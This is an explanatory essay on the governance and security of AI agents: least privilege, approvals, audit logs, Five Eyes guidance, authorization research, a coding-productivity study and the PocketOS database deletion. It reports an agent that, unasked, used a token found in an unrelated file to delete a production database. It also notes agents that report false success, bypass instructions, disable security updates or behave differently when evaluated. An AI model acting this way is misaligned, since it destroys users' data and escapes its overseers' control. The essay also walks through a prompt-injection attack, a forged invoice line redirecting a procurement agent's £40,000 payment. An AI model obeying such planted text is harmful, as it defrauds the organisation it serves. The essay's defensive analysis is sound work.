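# When Businesses and Consumers Are Justified in Using AI Agents

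## How AI agents act for people and firms

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to choose steps towards a goal someone has set, and software tools to carry those steps out. The steps can include sending messages, changing records, running code and spending money. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and process refunds. Individuals use them to book restaurants, order groceries and deal with their bank. A personal agent works for an individual and has access to that person's accounts or devices. An agent's deployer is the organisation or individual that puts it to use and decides what it may do (EU law uses the word more narrowly).

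Whether a deployer is justified in handing a task to an AI agent depends partly on how often the model gets the task right, but also a good deal on the arrangements around the model. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of research on agents, points out that a strong model may have no authority to act, while a deployer can give a weak one broad credentials. A model that errs once in a thousand tries may be a poor choice if that one error empties a bank account, and a much worse model may be good enough for sorting holiday photographs.

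### One task, step by step

Most people first encountered this kind of AI as a chatbot. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says that chatbots mainly generate responses, while agents "sense", "decide" and "act". *The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, describes a similar shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on a user's behalf.

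Suppose a customer is due to have a washing machine delivered on Tuesday and finds that she has to work that day. If she asks a chatbot for help, she gets text back, such as advice on where to look on the retailer's website or a draft message to the carrier. She still has to find the order number, pick a new slot and make the change herself.

An agent with access to her email and her account at the retailer goes through a loop instead. The software around the model first passes it her request and a list of tools it can call: search the email, look up an order, list free slots, change a slot. The model's first output is a call to search her inbox for the retailer's name. The software runs the search and returns the emails, which give the model an order number. The model then requests later slots from the retailer's system and gets a list in which Wednesday evening costs £15 and Thursday morning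 costs nothing. It picks Thursday, calls the tool that changes the slot and reads the confirmation. The task is now complete, so its last output is a message telling the customer that her machine will arrive on Thursday.

In Zhu and Cai's general description of the loop, the agent infers a next step, calls a tool, observes the result and bases the following step on that result. Describing this loop is much easier than making sure it works. The inbox may hold two orders from the same retailer. The list of slots may have loaded only in part. The agent may select Thursday, fail to submit the change, and report success anyway. Each result is also text that somebody else wrote, so the agent is exposed to prompt injection, in which someone places text in something the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Zhu and Cai therefore want verification to rest on the state of the outside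 system, here the retailer's order page, and not on the model's own account.

They write the system being assessed as S = (M, H, E, U). M is the model. H is the "harness", the software that gives the model its tools, holds the passwords and asks for approval. E is the environment, here the retailer's and carrier's systems, and U is the user or institution that delegates the task. Changing any one term gives a different system. Even with the same model, a deployer therefore faces a different decision when the harness can also cancel orders and claim refunds than when it can only list slots. People whom the agent's actions merely affect, such as the delivery driver, are not part of U, because they neither delegated anything nor operate the system.

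### Limits, checks and repairs

A handful of terms from computer security describe what a deployer can do about all this.

Access control is the technical rules that determine which data an agent can reach and which actions it can take, regardless of its instructions. The retailer's system might let the agent's login change the date but not the delivery address. Those rules can follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Under this principle, the customer's agent could change only this one order, and its permission would expire that evening.

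Prior approval means that a person must agree before an action takes effect. For example, the agent fills in the Wednesday slot, but the customer has to confirm the £15 fee. If she clicks "always allow", she gives a standing permission, which covers all later actions of the same kind. Under monitoring, a person or a program watches the agent and can stop it. The retailer might run a program that suspends any login that moves forty deliveries in a minute.

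An audit log records which person or program did what, and when. If the machine arrives on the wrong day, the retailer can use the log to find out which login moved the delivery. An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects in practice, at a known cost and in time to matter. Moving the delivery to Tuesday can be undone on Sunday, while the old slot is still open, but not after the van has left without the machine.

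None of these safeguards can replace the others. A log prevents nothing by itself, and approval is only as good as the approver's attention. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, and that their logs can grow so long and repetitive that useful information is hard to find. It also says that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. This seems sound, because an agent that mistakes a harmful action for a harmless one would probably also fail to ask for approval.

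### Instructions and enforced limits

A deployer can try to prevent an agent from deleting records in two ways. One is to write "do not delete" in the agent's instructions. This becomes part of the model's input, along with the user's request and any tool results, and it works only if the model follows it. The other is to give the agent's login no permission to delete, so the database refuses any delete command the model produces.

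The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the gap with an invented scenario. An organisation sets up an agent to install software patches on company devices and grants it broad write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The insider does not belong to the privileged IT group, but the agent's permissions allow the deletion, and nothing checks who made the request. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone uses it to exercise access they do not have themselves. An instruction never to delete logs might have helped, but the agencies warn that agents built on language models may bypass system-level instructions in pursuit of an objective. They recommend controls outside the model, with agents run where they have no write access to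 logs and any request to delete logs held until a human has reviewed it.

Instructions are still useful, and the same agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules as one layer among several. Access control can stop the customer's agent from changing the address, but it cannot stop the agent from choosing Thursday morning when that doesn't suit her, because permission to choose a date includes permission to choose a bad one. Within what the permissions allow, the outcome depends on the model, the instructions, and whoever catches the errors.

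Enforced limits can also be flawed. If a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit one that should have expired. Still, for preventing one specific, serious harm, withholding a permission is much stronger protection than a written instruction. When someone claims that an agent "cannot" do something, it helps to ask whether the agent lacks the permission or has only been told not to do it.

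### Who does these jobs

In a larger firm, different people set the agent's limits, watch it and answer for the results. At home, most of these jobs still exist, but they fall to the user or to companies the user has little power to bargain with. A typical division of these jobs looks like this:

| Job | In a firm | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Setting what the agent can reach | Administrator | The user, within the options that the makers of the agent and the device offer |
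| Deciding which tasks to hand over, and approving risky steps | Manager | The user |
| Watching for trouble and stopping it | Security team | The agent's maker; the bank, for payments |
| Examining the record afterwards | Auditor | The user, if the agent's maker provides a readable history |
| Settling who pays for a mistake | Contract with the supplier | The maker's standard terms, the bank's rules and consumer law |

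The firm's arrangement lets more than one person catch a mistake, an advantage that has little to do with expertise. If the administrator grants too much access, the security team or the auditor has a chance to notice. A private user who clicks through a request for access also approves the agent's actions later, and may be just as hurried then.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) states that businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. A contract may let a firm recover money from its supplier, but it does not remove the firm's duty to its customers.

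Small firms often resemble households more than they resemble large firms. The owner of a café who connects an agent to the business's email and bank account is administrator, manager and auditor at once, and has probably accepted the supplier's standard terms. There is little direct evidence on how small firms govern agents, but figures on AI in general are consistent with this. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found in June 2026 that businesses in retail, accommodation and food services, among other industries, most commonly reported getting their AI as free-to-use software. It also found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more staff reported using it. ONS suggests that part of that gap may come from employees who use AI tools on their own initiative. The firm's administrator may never have set any limits on such use, and this can happen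 in large firms too.

### How common agents are

Large organisations are also more likely than smaller ones to report scaling AI agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, carried out in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in one or more functions, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. These figures are not estimates for business as a whole. Nearly nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations regularly used AI of some kind. By comparison, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports from a nationally representative survey that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used any AI from December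 2025 to May 2026, so the share using agents must be lower still.

Consumers are at an earlier stage. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) describes a June survey of 7,675 US adults in which 8% said they used agentic AI. Forty percent would hand over at least one everyday task, but no single task attracted more than about 12%. The public relations firm behind the survey sells help with how brands appear in AI answers, so it has an interest in high numbers. EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026) reports that 16% of more than 18,000 people in 23 markets had, in the previous six months, used AI that acted for them without human intervention. That definition includes self-driving taxis, so the 10% who said they had used an agent to buy products is perhaps the more useful number here.

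### Five questions to ask of any case

Deployments as different as a coding agent at a bank and a shopping agent on a phone can be compared by asking what each agent could access, who checked it, which of its actions could be undone, who bore any losses, and what was gained.

The first question is what rights the agent actually held, which may go well beyond what its deployer intended. A login that can move one delivery may also be able to cancel every order in the account. The second is whether someone checking the agent had the information, time and power to say no. Zhu and Cai warn that an available takeover button does not prove effective control. An approval box that people click without reading doesn't prove it either. The third is whether the action can still be undone when somebody would realistically notice the error, which may be long after the agent has finished.

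These three questions overlap with what Zhu and Cai call justified delegation, a rule of thumb that an agent should be allowed to do more only as evidence accumulates that its authority is limited, its failures are detected, and people can recover from them. An agent could meet all these conditions and still leave its user worse off, or benefit its user by harming someone else, which is why the question about losses is also needed. If the customer's agent books the wrong day, she loses a morning, but she chose to take that risk. The driver who makes a wasted trip is a third party, a person affected by an agent's action who neither uses the agent nor agreed to its use. Zhu and Cai argue that people in his position need their own means of notice, complaint and remedy.

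Deployers may find it harder than expected to judge what they gain from an agent. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any effect on their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same share as the year before. The survey covered AI in general, and agents may do better or worse. A fair assessment also compares the agent with the next best way of getting the task done. For the washing machine, that is about five minutes on the retailer's website. For a firm's repetitive paperwork, it may be ordinary software or, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest, dropping a low-value process.

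## Government security advice to organisations: narrow access and low-risk tasks

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published on 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They add that no agent should have broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

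A firm does not break the law merely by ignoring this advice, which the agencies wrote for government, critical infrastructure and industry. They argue mostly from uncertainty, because methods for testing the security of agents are immature and small changes in wording can alter the results. Until testing improves, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The agencies give no figures on how often agents fail and illustrate the dangers with invented scenarios, so the case for their advice depends on whether those scenarios are realistic.

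The agencies also want organisations to consider other ways of handling repetitive work, including simplifying or dropping processes of little value. A firm that wants an agent to chase managers for signatures on £30 purchases could stop requiring the signatures, which would remove the work without creating a new login that someone could steal.

### Five kinds of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort the risks into five kinds. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its work requires, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requester's. Design and configuration risks come from how people put the system together. In one scenario, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permission decisions stored at start-up. An attacker who has taken over a scheduling component uses those stored decisions to reach customers'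 accounts, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require reboots. The agencies also count deception and prompt injection as behaviour risks. Structural risks come from connecting many agents and tools, so that one agent's invented answer becomes the next agent's input. Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. If several agents contributed to a wrong payment, their scattered logs may not show which one caused it.

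An organisation can reduce privilege and configuration risks itself, whichever model it uses, but it has much less influence over how the model behaves. This is a large part of the case for limiting access.

### The procurement agent

One of the agencies' scenarios combines several of these risks. An organisation sets up a procurement agent to handle purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents start relying on the procurement agent's output and trusting its actions. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, gains all the agent's access through it, and changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, which delays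 discovery.

An attacker could move money by tampering with a minor tool. Suppose a procurement agent uses a tool that converts suppliers' PDF invoices into plain text. The attacker alters the tool so that it adds a line to the text of one invoice, stating that the supplier has changed banks and that £40,000 is due today. The agent reads the text as part of its job and has permission to update the supplier's bank details and approve the payment, so it does both. The finance system accepts the agent's login and pays, so the attacker never needs a password for that system.

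The attacker has turned the procurement agent into a confused deputy, a term that predates AI agents. A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from one party, takes requests from another, and cannot tell which authority a given request should draw on. The agent has the organisation's authority to pay, but only an outsider's word that this payment is due. Ordinary access control does not catch the mistake because it checks whether the caller is allowed to make payments, which the agent is.

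In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents make the problem harder to contain. A model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on whatever text it has just read, and the authority behind an action is spread over people, companies, agents and services. The malicious request also arrives inside a document or email, whereas older attacks used an explicit command. The review therefore treats prompt injection as a way around permissions as well as a weakness in how models handle language. A filter for suspicious text will sometimes fail, and an attacker can keep trying. The damage then depends mainly on what the agent is authorised to do at that moment.

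### How authority passes from user to tool

Surapani and colleagues trace authority through five layers. A user requests a task, and the operator (their word for the deployer) sets the policy and supplies the credentials. A main agent divides up the task, sub-agents carry out the parts, and tools or outside services perform the final actions. Each layer should have less authority than the one above it. For example, a sub-agent that summarises invoices doesn't need permission to pay them. In practice, the main agent may pass on only part of the user's request, along with a login that allows far more than that part requires.

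One of their examples is a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. A sub-agent finds one for $847 and tries to charge the user's card. To decide properly whether to allow this, a system would need to know:

- which people and agents stand behind the request;
- what operation the sub-agent wants to perform;
- which service would perform it;
- the details, such as the amount, the card and the airline;
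- the limits on the task, here a flight to Tokyo on that date for at most $1,500;
- the timing, including whether the agent has already made a payment in this session;
- the evidence behind the choice, such as the user's request and the search results.

A payment service usually gets much less information. It can verify the agent's login and may know a spending limit, but the login does not show who asked for the flight or what they asked for. The review describes this as the parts of the system passing along a credential without the task.

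From failures like this one, the review derives seven requirements. The table applies them to the procurement agent.

| Requirement | For the procurement agent | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable actions | Every payment traces back to a named person | The trail breaks between organisations |
| Explicit delegation | Someone has set out which suppliers, amounts and dates it may handle | A standard way to turn a plain-language task into enforceable limits |
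| Authority that only narrows | An agent that may only read invoices cannot give another agent the right to pay them | A way for the receiving system to verify this across different software |
| Limits on combined information | It cannot piece together secrets from contracts, emails and accounts | Any mechanism that sets such a limit |
| Validity tied to the task | Its right to pay ends when the purchase is complete or cancelled | Credentials that follow the task and not just the clock |
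| An independent check on each action | Software outside the model can refuse a payment | A standard for where the check sits |
| Tamper-resistant records | It cannot rewrite its own history | A way to match records across organisations |

Surapani and colleagues offer the list as a proposal. Many of their sources are preprints, and two of the authors rated how well existing methods meet each requirement. Even so, the ratings distinguish between systems. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform, does fairly well on attributable actions, checks and records, but it does nothing to narrow authority as one agent calls another or to limit what an agent can infer by combining sources. A firm with a single agent and a fixed set of tools can start with attributable actions, independent checks and good records, and leave the other requirements until its system grows.

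### The same attack with the recommended controls

Mondaq's legal update *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* counts more than 100 recommendations in the agencies' guidance. Six of them apply directly to the forged invoice.

The agencies want each agent to have a separate identity, with its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a register, and systems to reject any agent or key not listed there. If the invoice converter has its own identity, it cannot simply log in to the finance system as the procurement agent. But separate identities do not protect against the extra line in the invoice, because the genuine procurement agent makes that payment using its own identity.

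**Short-lived credentials** expire when a job ends, and for sensitive actions the agent receives one only when it needs it. An attacker who copies the agent's login on Monday will probably find it useless on Tuesday. Short-lived credentials would not stop the forged invoice either, because the agent reads the extra line while processing a real batch of invoices, when its credential is valid.

The organisation in the scenario checked permissions once. The agencies want a central service to verify identity and permission for every request, which would catch the agent if it tried to use access it no longer had. Such a check can catch more if it also has information about the agent's task and the source of its instructions. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a line asking for the user's salary details to be sent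 to an outside address. Even if nobody recognises the line as an attack, the check blocks both steps needed to carry it out. It refuses access to the salary record because the task covers only the calendar. It refuses the outgoing email because the task includes no right to send anything and the instruction to send it came from an untrusted text.

The procurement case is harder because the agent's job is to pay invoices. A check that covers only whether the agent may make payments will let the £40,000 through. The check also needs to include where the new bank details came from, and flag the change as suspect if they came from an invoice. A check close to the model can have that information, but a sub-agent might reach the finance system by a route that bypasses it. A check inside the finance system is much harder to bypass, but it may receive only a valid login and a payee. The review therefore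 recommends checks in both places. It also warns that a full check could take tens or hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, 200 checks would add 20 seconds to a purchase, a delay few procurement offices would notice.

The agencies suggest giving agents separate duties, for example having one read and another act. If the agent that reads invoices cannot change bank details or approve payments, the altered converter can no longer carry out the whole fraud by misleading that agent alone. The fraud may still succeed if the paying agent accepts whatever the reading agent passes on, which is the kind of trust that had built up in the scenario. For moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but this adds little protection here if they all read the same doctored text.

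The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action. An approver would stop the fraud by phoning the supplier on a number already on file, but has little reason to refuse if the request shows only "Pay £40,000 to existing supplier?" Surapani and colleagues want the request to show what influenced it. In this case, it would show that the bank details changed today and that the change came from an invoice. Approvers may not read such requests carefully in practice.

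**Logs the agent cannot alter** would not have stopped the payment, and on their own they might not have sped up its discovery. The logs in the scenario were accurate and nobody had tampered with them, but they looked normal because a trusted agent had carried out every action. A more useful log would record which tool supplied the bank details and who had asked for the purchase. Few organisations seem to have this. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, only 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The review cites this figure but warns that such surveys may reflect commercial interests.

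A simpler measure would have prevented this particular fraud. If the agent could draft payments but not approve them, and could not edit bank details, the forged line would have produced only a draft. Someone in accounts would have to release each payment, so the organisation would save less time than it hoped. That person could still be fooled, but their job includes checking for fraud.

### What "low-risk" describes

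The agencies do not define "low-risk" tasks. Oliver Wyman's *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise* offers one way to identify them, by sorting tasks according to the consequences of a mistake. Mistakes in generating ideas do little harm because people discard most of the suggestions anyway, while mistakes in assessing credit risk are more serious.

Giving agents low-risk tasks helps more with accidental errors than with attackers, who have no reason to stick to the assigned task. Summarising a manager's inbox is low-risk as far as errors go, because a poor summary wastes a few minutes. But if the agent's login can also send and delete email, anyone who gains control of the agent may be able to do both in the manager's name. The agencies make a similar point when they write that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce.

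So whether a deployment is low-risk depends on the agent's access as well as its task. The task largely determines how much harm ordinary mistakes do, while access limits how much harm the agent can do at all. A deployment is low-risk only if the organisation could tolerate the worst thing the agent could do with its login. By this test, the procurement agent was high-risk from its first day, even when it was only answering suppliers' questions.

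Risk also depends on supervision. Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* includes an example from Australia's National AI Centre, in which a chatbot is low-risk when it handles easy queries in office hours while an employee monitors it. The same chatbot becomes riskier if it runs day and night unsupervised and starts to answer difficult queries.

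Surapani and colleagues rate individual actions instead of whole tasks. Low-risk reads need only a narrow credential and a log entry, while the server makes a further check on medium-risk operations. A person must give fresh approval for payments, deletions, external messages, permission changes and software releases. This seems more workable than rating whole tasks, because a single purchase can involve reading a catalogue, drafting an order and paying for it. The review acknowledges that a gap remains, since an agent may have permission to read a confidential contract and permission to send an email, and the harm comes from doing one after the other.

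### Whether firms keep to the limit

Some organisations were probably already using agents for more than low-risk tasks when the agencies advised against it. The guidance begins with the statement that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical capabilities. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, said much the same when it announced the guidance. Its summary of the recommendations included restricting access but not limiting agents to low-risk tasks.

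Other firms have been more careful. PYMNTS's *Trust Issues Keep Firms Cautious About Agentic AI Rollouts* describes companies that keep agents in isolated test environments, build them for specific tasks, or have people oversee them. Dynamic Business reported in November 2026 that 43% of small Australian businesses use AI but almost none use agents yet. Adoption figures alone cannot show how many firms exceed the limit, because a company "scaling agents" may be using them to sort holiday requests or to pay suppliers.

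Readers of the guidance also disagree about how strict the rule is. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* says to use agents only where strictly necessary, which is stricter than the original. Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* says agents should "ideally" do only low-risk tasks, which is weaker. Mondaq suggests that organisations weigh the recommendations against business priorities, the pace of innovation and their risk tolerance, which would make it easy for a firm to set the rule aside if it wanted to.

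The agencies have not softened this advice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), issued in July and last modified in September, keeps the limit. The Australian agency gave individuals similar advice in August, after a personal agent interfered with a gym's waiting list.

Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* expects public and private organisations to adopt the guidance. It also argues that general guidance has inherent limits, and cites the agencies' admission that evaluation methods are still evolving. Forrester, a research firm, is promoting its own framework as the remedy, but the criticism is fair. The agencies tell firms to rate actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but don't specify what rating is too high.

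However, agents may be least useful for the tasks the agencies consider safest. The agencies say that agents can automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. McKinsey's *One year of agentic AI* argues that agents could add more complexity and uncertainty than value to standardised, predictable work. It says they are more promising for work that varies a lot from case to case, such as extracting complex financial information. One financial-services company used agents for this to reduce the amount of checking people had to do. McKinsey advises companies on using AI, so it has an interest in ambitious projects.

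The objection weakens the agencies' case less than it first appears to, because a task's variability does not determine its risk. McKinsey's examples of predictable work are investor onboarding and regulatory disclosures, where mistakes can be expensive. Sorting thousands of free-text customer comments is highly variable work, but a few misfiled comments do little harm, provided that the agent cannot reply to customers or see their payment details. Such work suits an agent and still falls within the agencies' limit. But firms that expect agents to take over their most valuable work will forgo much of the benefit they hoped for if they keep to that limit.

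Security rules that are too burdensome could leave an organisation with less control than it had before. Surapani and colleagues warn that when the approved way of setting up an agent is difficult, people go around it, leaving the organisation with unregistered agents running on borrowed logins. They propose making it the easiest option to register an agent and get it a login with narrow access.

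### Widening an agent's role

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend graduated autonomy, in which organisations deploy agents in phases, increase their access and independence step by step, and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's role. The guidance's introduction says to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but its conclusion says to begin with such tasks, which suggests that higher-risk ones may follow.

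One way to reconcile the two is to let autonomy grow while the tasks stay low-risk. An agent that sorts customer comments might begin by proposing a category for each one, and later file them without asking. This reading fits the agencies' advice that agents approved for low-risk tasks should be unable to move into higher-risk activities on their own. But it does not explain why the agencies also recommend increasing access, or why they set out approval procedures for high-stakes actions. Some of those procedures, though probably not all, make sense as a precaution in case a low-risk agent goes beyond its approved tasks.

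The limit makes more sense as a starting point that holds until an organisation has good evidence for going further. This reading also fits the agencies' statement that their caution applies until security practices and standards mature. It makes the two pieces of advice compatible, but the guidance is incomplete because it does not specify what evidence would be enough or who should judge it.

A good record on easy tasks is not enough to justify wider access. If the procurement agent drafts payments for six months without a mistake, that is decent evidence that it can handle ordinary invoices. It is weak evidence that the agent can handle forged ones, because nobody had much reason to attack an agent that could not pay. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. It is therefore better to treat each increase in access as a new decision than as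 a reward for past performance, and Surapani and colleagues likewise want fresh approval whenever an agent gains a new tool. Before letting the procurement agent pay anyone, the organisation could test it with forged invoices. If the agent passed, its first payments could be limited to £200 each, to existing suppliers whose bank details it cannot change.

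## Coding agents in companies: reviewed code and a deleted database

A coding agent writes and changes software. It often runs on a developer's computer, where it can read files, run programs and send requests over the internet, sometimes using passwords and keys stored there. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend much narrower access.

Two companies that gave agents such access had very different results. At one, a software company, developers who used coding agents came to submit about twice as many code changes as before, with no sign of a sudden drop in quality. At the other, PocketOS, an agent deleted the live database that car-rental firms needed to run their businesses. Both companies had used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude models. But the first company's results come from proposed code changes, which colleagues or programs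 could check before they took effect, while the PocketOS agent sent a command straight to a live system.

### How a code change can be undone

Suppose a developer at a car-rental software firm asks an agent to fix a bug that charges a late fee to customers who return the car within a half-hour grace period. The firm keeps its code under version control, a system that stores every saved version and records who made it. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of versions, so the main code stays unchanged. When the agent finishes, it opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main code. The pull request shows every line the agent added or removed.

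Automated tests then run on the new code. One test might create a booking that ends ten minutes late and check that the fee is zero. A colleague or another AI program reviews the changes and accepts them, rejects them or asks for more work. Until someone merges the pull request, the firm can discard the changes by closing it, and loses only the time spent.

Undoing the change after the merge takes more work. A developer submits a revert, a new change that restores the earlier lines, and the firm releases the software again. But a revert restores only the code. If the agent's fix doubled every late fee and the firm noticed three days later, a revert would stop the overcharging but would not refund the customers. If the new code had erased bookings, the firm would need a backup of its data to recover them, and version control does not normally provide one.

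Tests and review therefore matter most for code that handles money or records, because the effects of a mistake can remain after the code is fixed. Code that sets a button's colour needs much less checking.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity through AI within twelve months. The company measured progress by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. It gave the researchers, none of whom worked there, its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

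In the first four months of 2025, before the mandate, the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, 2.09 times as many. The 246 developers active throughout the period increased their output by a factor of 2.3, so changes in staff do not explain the rise. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

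Output could have risen for reasons unrelated to AI, and the developers who adopted AI early were already more productive than their colleagues. He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output after adopting an AI tool with the same person's output before. They used 113 developers with no recorded use of the tools, alongside 451 adopters, to estimate what would have happened anyway. Their basic model is:

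log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁ Adoptedᵢₜ + β₂ Postₜ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i submitted in month t, and αᵢ is that developer's usual level. Adopted equals 1 in months when the developer used an AI tool, and Post equals 1 in months after the mandate. The last term, ε, is what the model doesn't explain. The estimate for β₁ is 0.354, and because the model uses logarithms, output rose by a factor of e^0.354, or about 1.42. The estimate for the mandate, β₂, is only 0.093, or about 10%. In a stricter version, which compares developers only with colleagues in the same calendar month, the gain from adoption is about 22%.

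These figures average a developer's first month with the tool and their tenth. When He and colleagues also accounted for accumulated use, the stricter model gave a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use reached in April 2026. They treat this as their main estimate. The overall figure of 2.09 is higher because it includes everything else that raised output across the company.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in the figures on accumulated use, because developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written lines.

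Developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pull requests to raise the number their employer counts, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer working hours explain part of the rise, but extra working days account for at most about a fifth of it at April 2026 levels of use. These figures don't show that the extra code was useful, because agents can write more lines than a task needs, and He and colleagues had no way to measure what the added lines accomplished.

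The researchers describe their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because the company was nearly ideal for such tools. It was young and enthusiastic about AI, did not cap spending on the tools, and had many new code repositories (the collections of files that make up a program). In repositories created since 2022, adoption raised output by 44%. In older ones, the estimated increase was 12%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A bank with decades-old payment software should probably expect a gain closer to 12%.

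### Who checked the extra code

The company's number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. According to He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at about half.

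Despite this, the usual warning signs hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, though it means the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.

The revert figures are encouraging but weak evidence of quality. Developers revert faulty code only if someone notices the fault, and reviewers who approve code without comment may notice fewer faults. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can also take much longer to cause trouble than the study lasted. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell how many of those fixes repaired old faults and how many repaired new ones that agents introduced, although they found that developers were no more likely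 to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but leave open whether there was slower harm.

By the end of the study, about a third of pull requests were decided without any human review. This may be acceptable for changes that are easy to revert, but it is harder to defend for code that deletes customers' records. The researchers recommend that firms decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and keep track of which code people no longer read.

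### Whether more code means more value

The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to roughly $19 per pull request. That is cheap if each pull request saves a developer an hour, but the figure excludes other tools and the time people spent reviewing.

A pull request is also only an intermediate product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Someone still has to decide what to build, make the parts work together and find users. The McKinsey survey showed a similar gap between productivity and profit, although it covered much more than coding.

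However, a firm may be justified in using coding agents that save only a modest amount of time, rather than doubling output, if it can check each change and easily undo a bad one. It should be more cautious when one mistake could cost more than years of such savings.

### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its side in a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events.

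On Friday 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is for testing software without touching production, the live system that customers use. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

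To do this, it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. Crane says the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed the agent to delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's identifier. Railway's system immediately deleted the volume, which held PocketOS's production database, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

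PocketOS had separated its test and live environments, but the agent moved from the test environment to the live one using an access token that worked in both.

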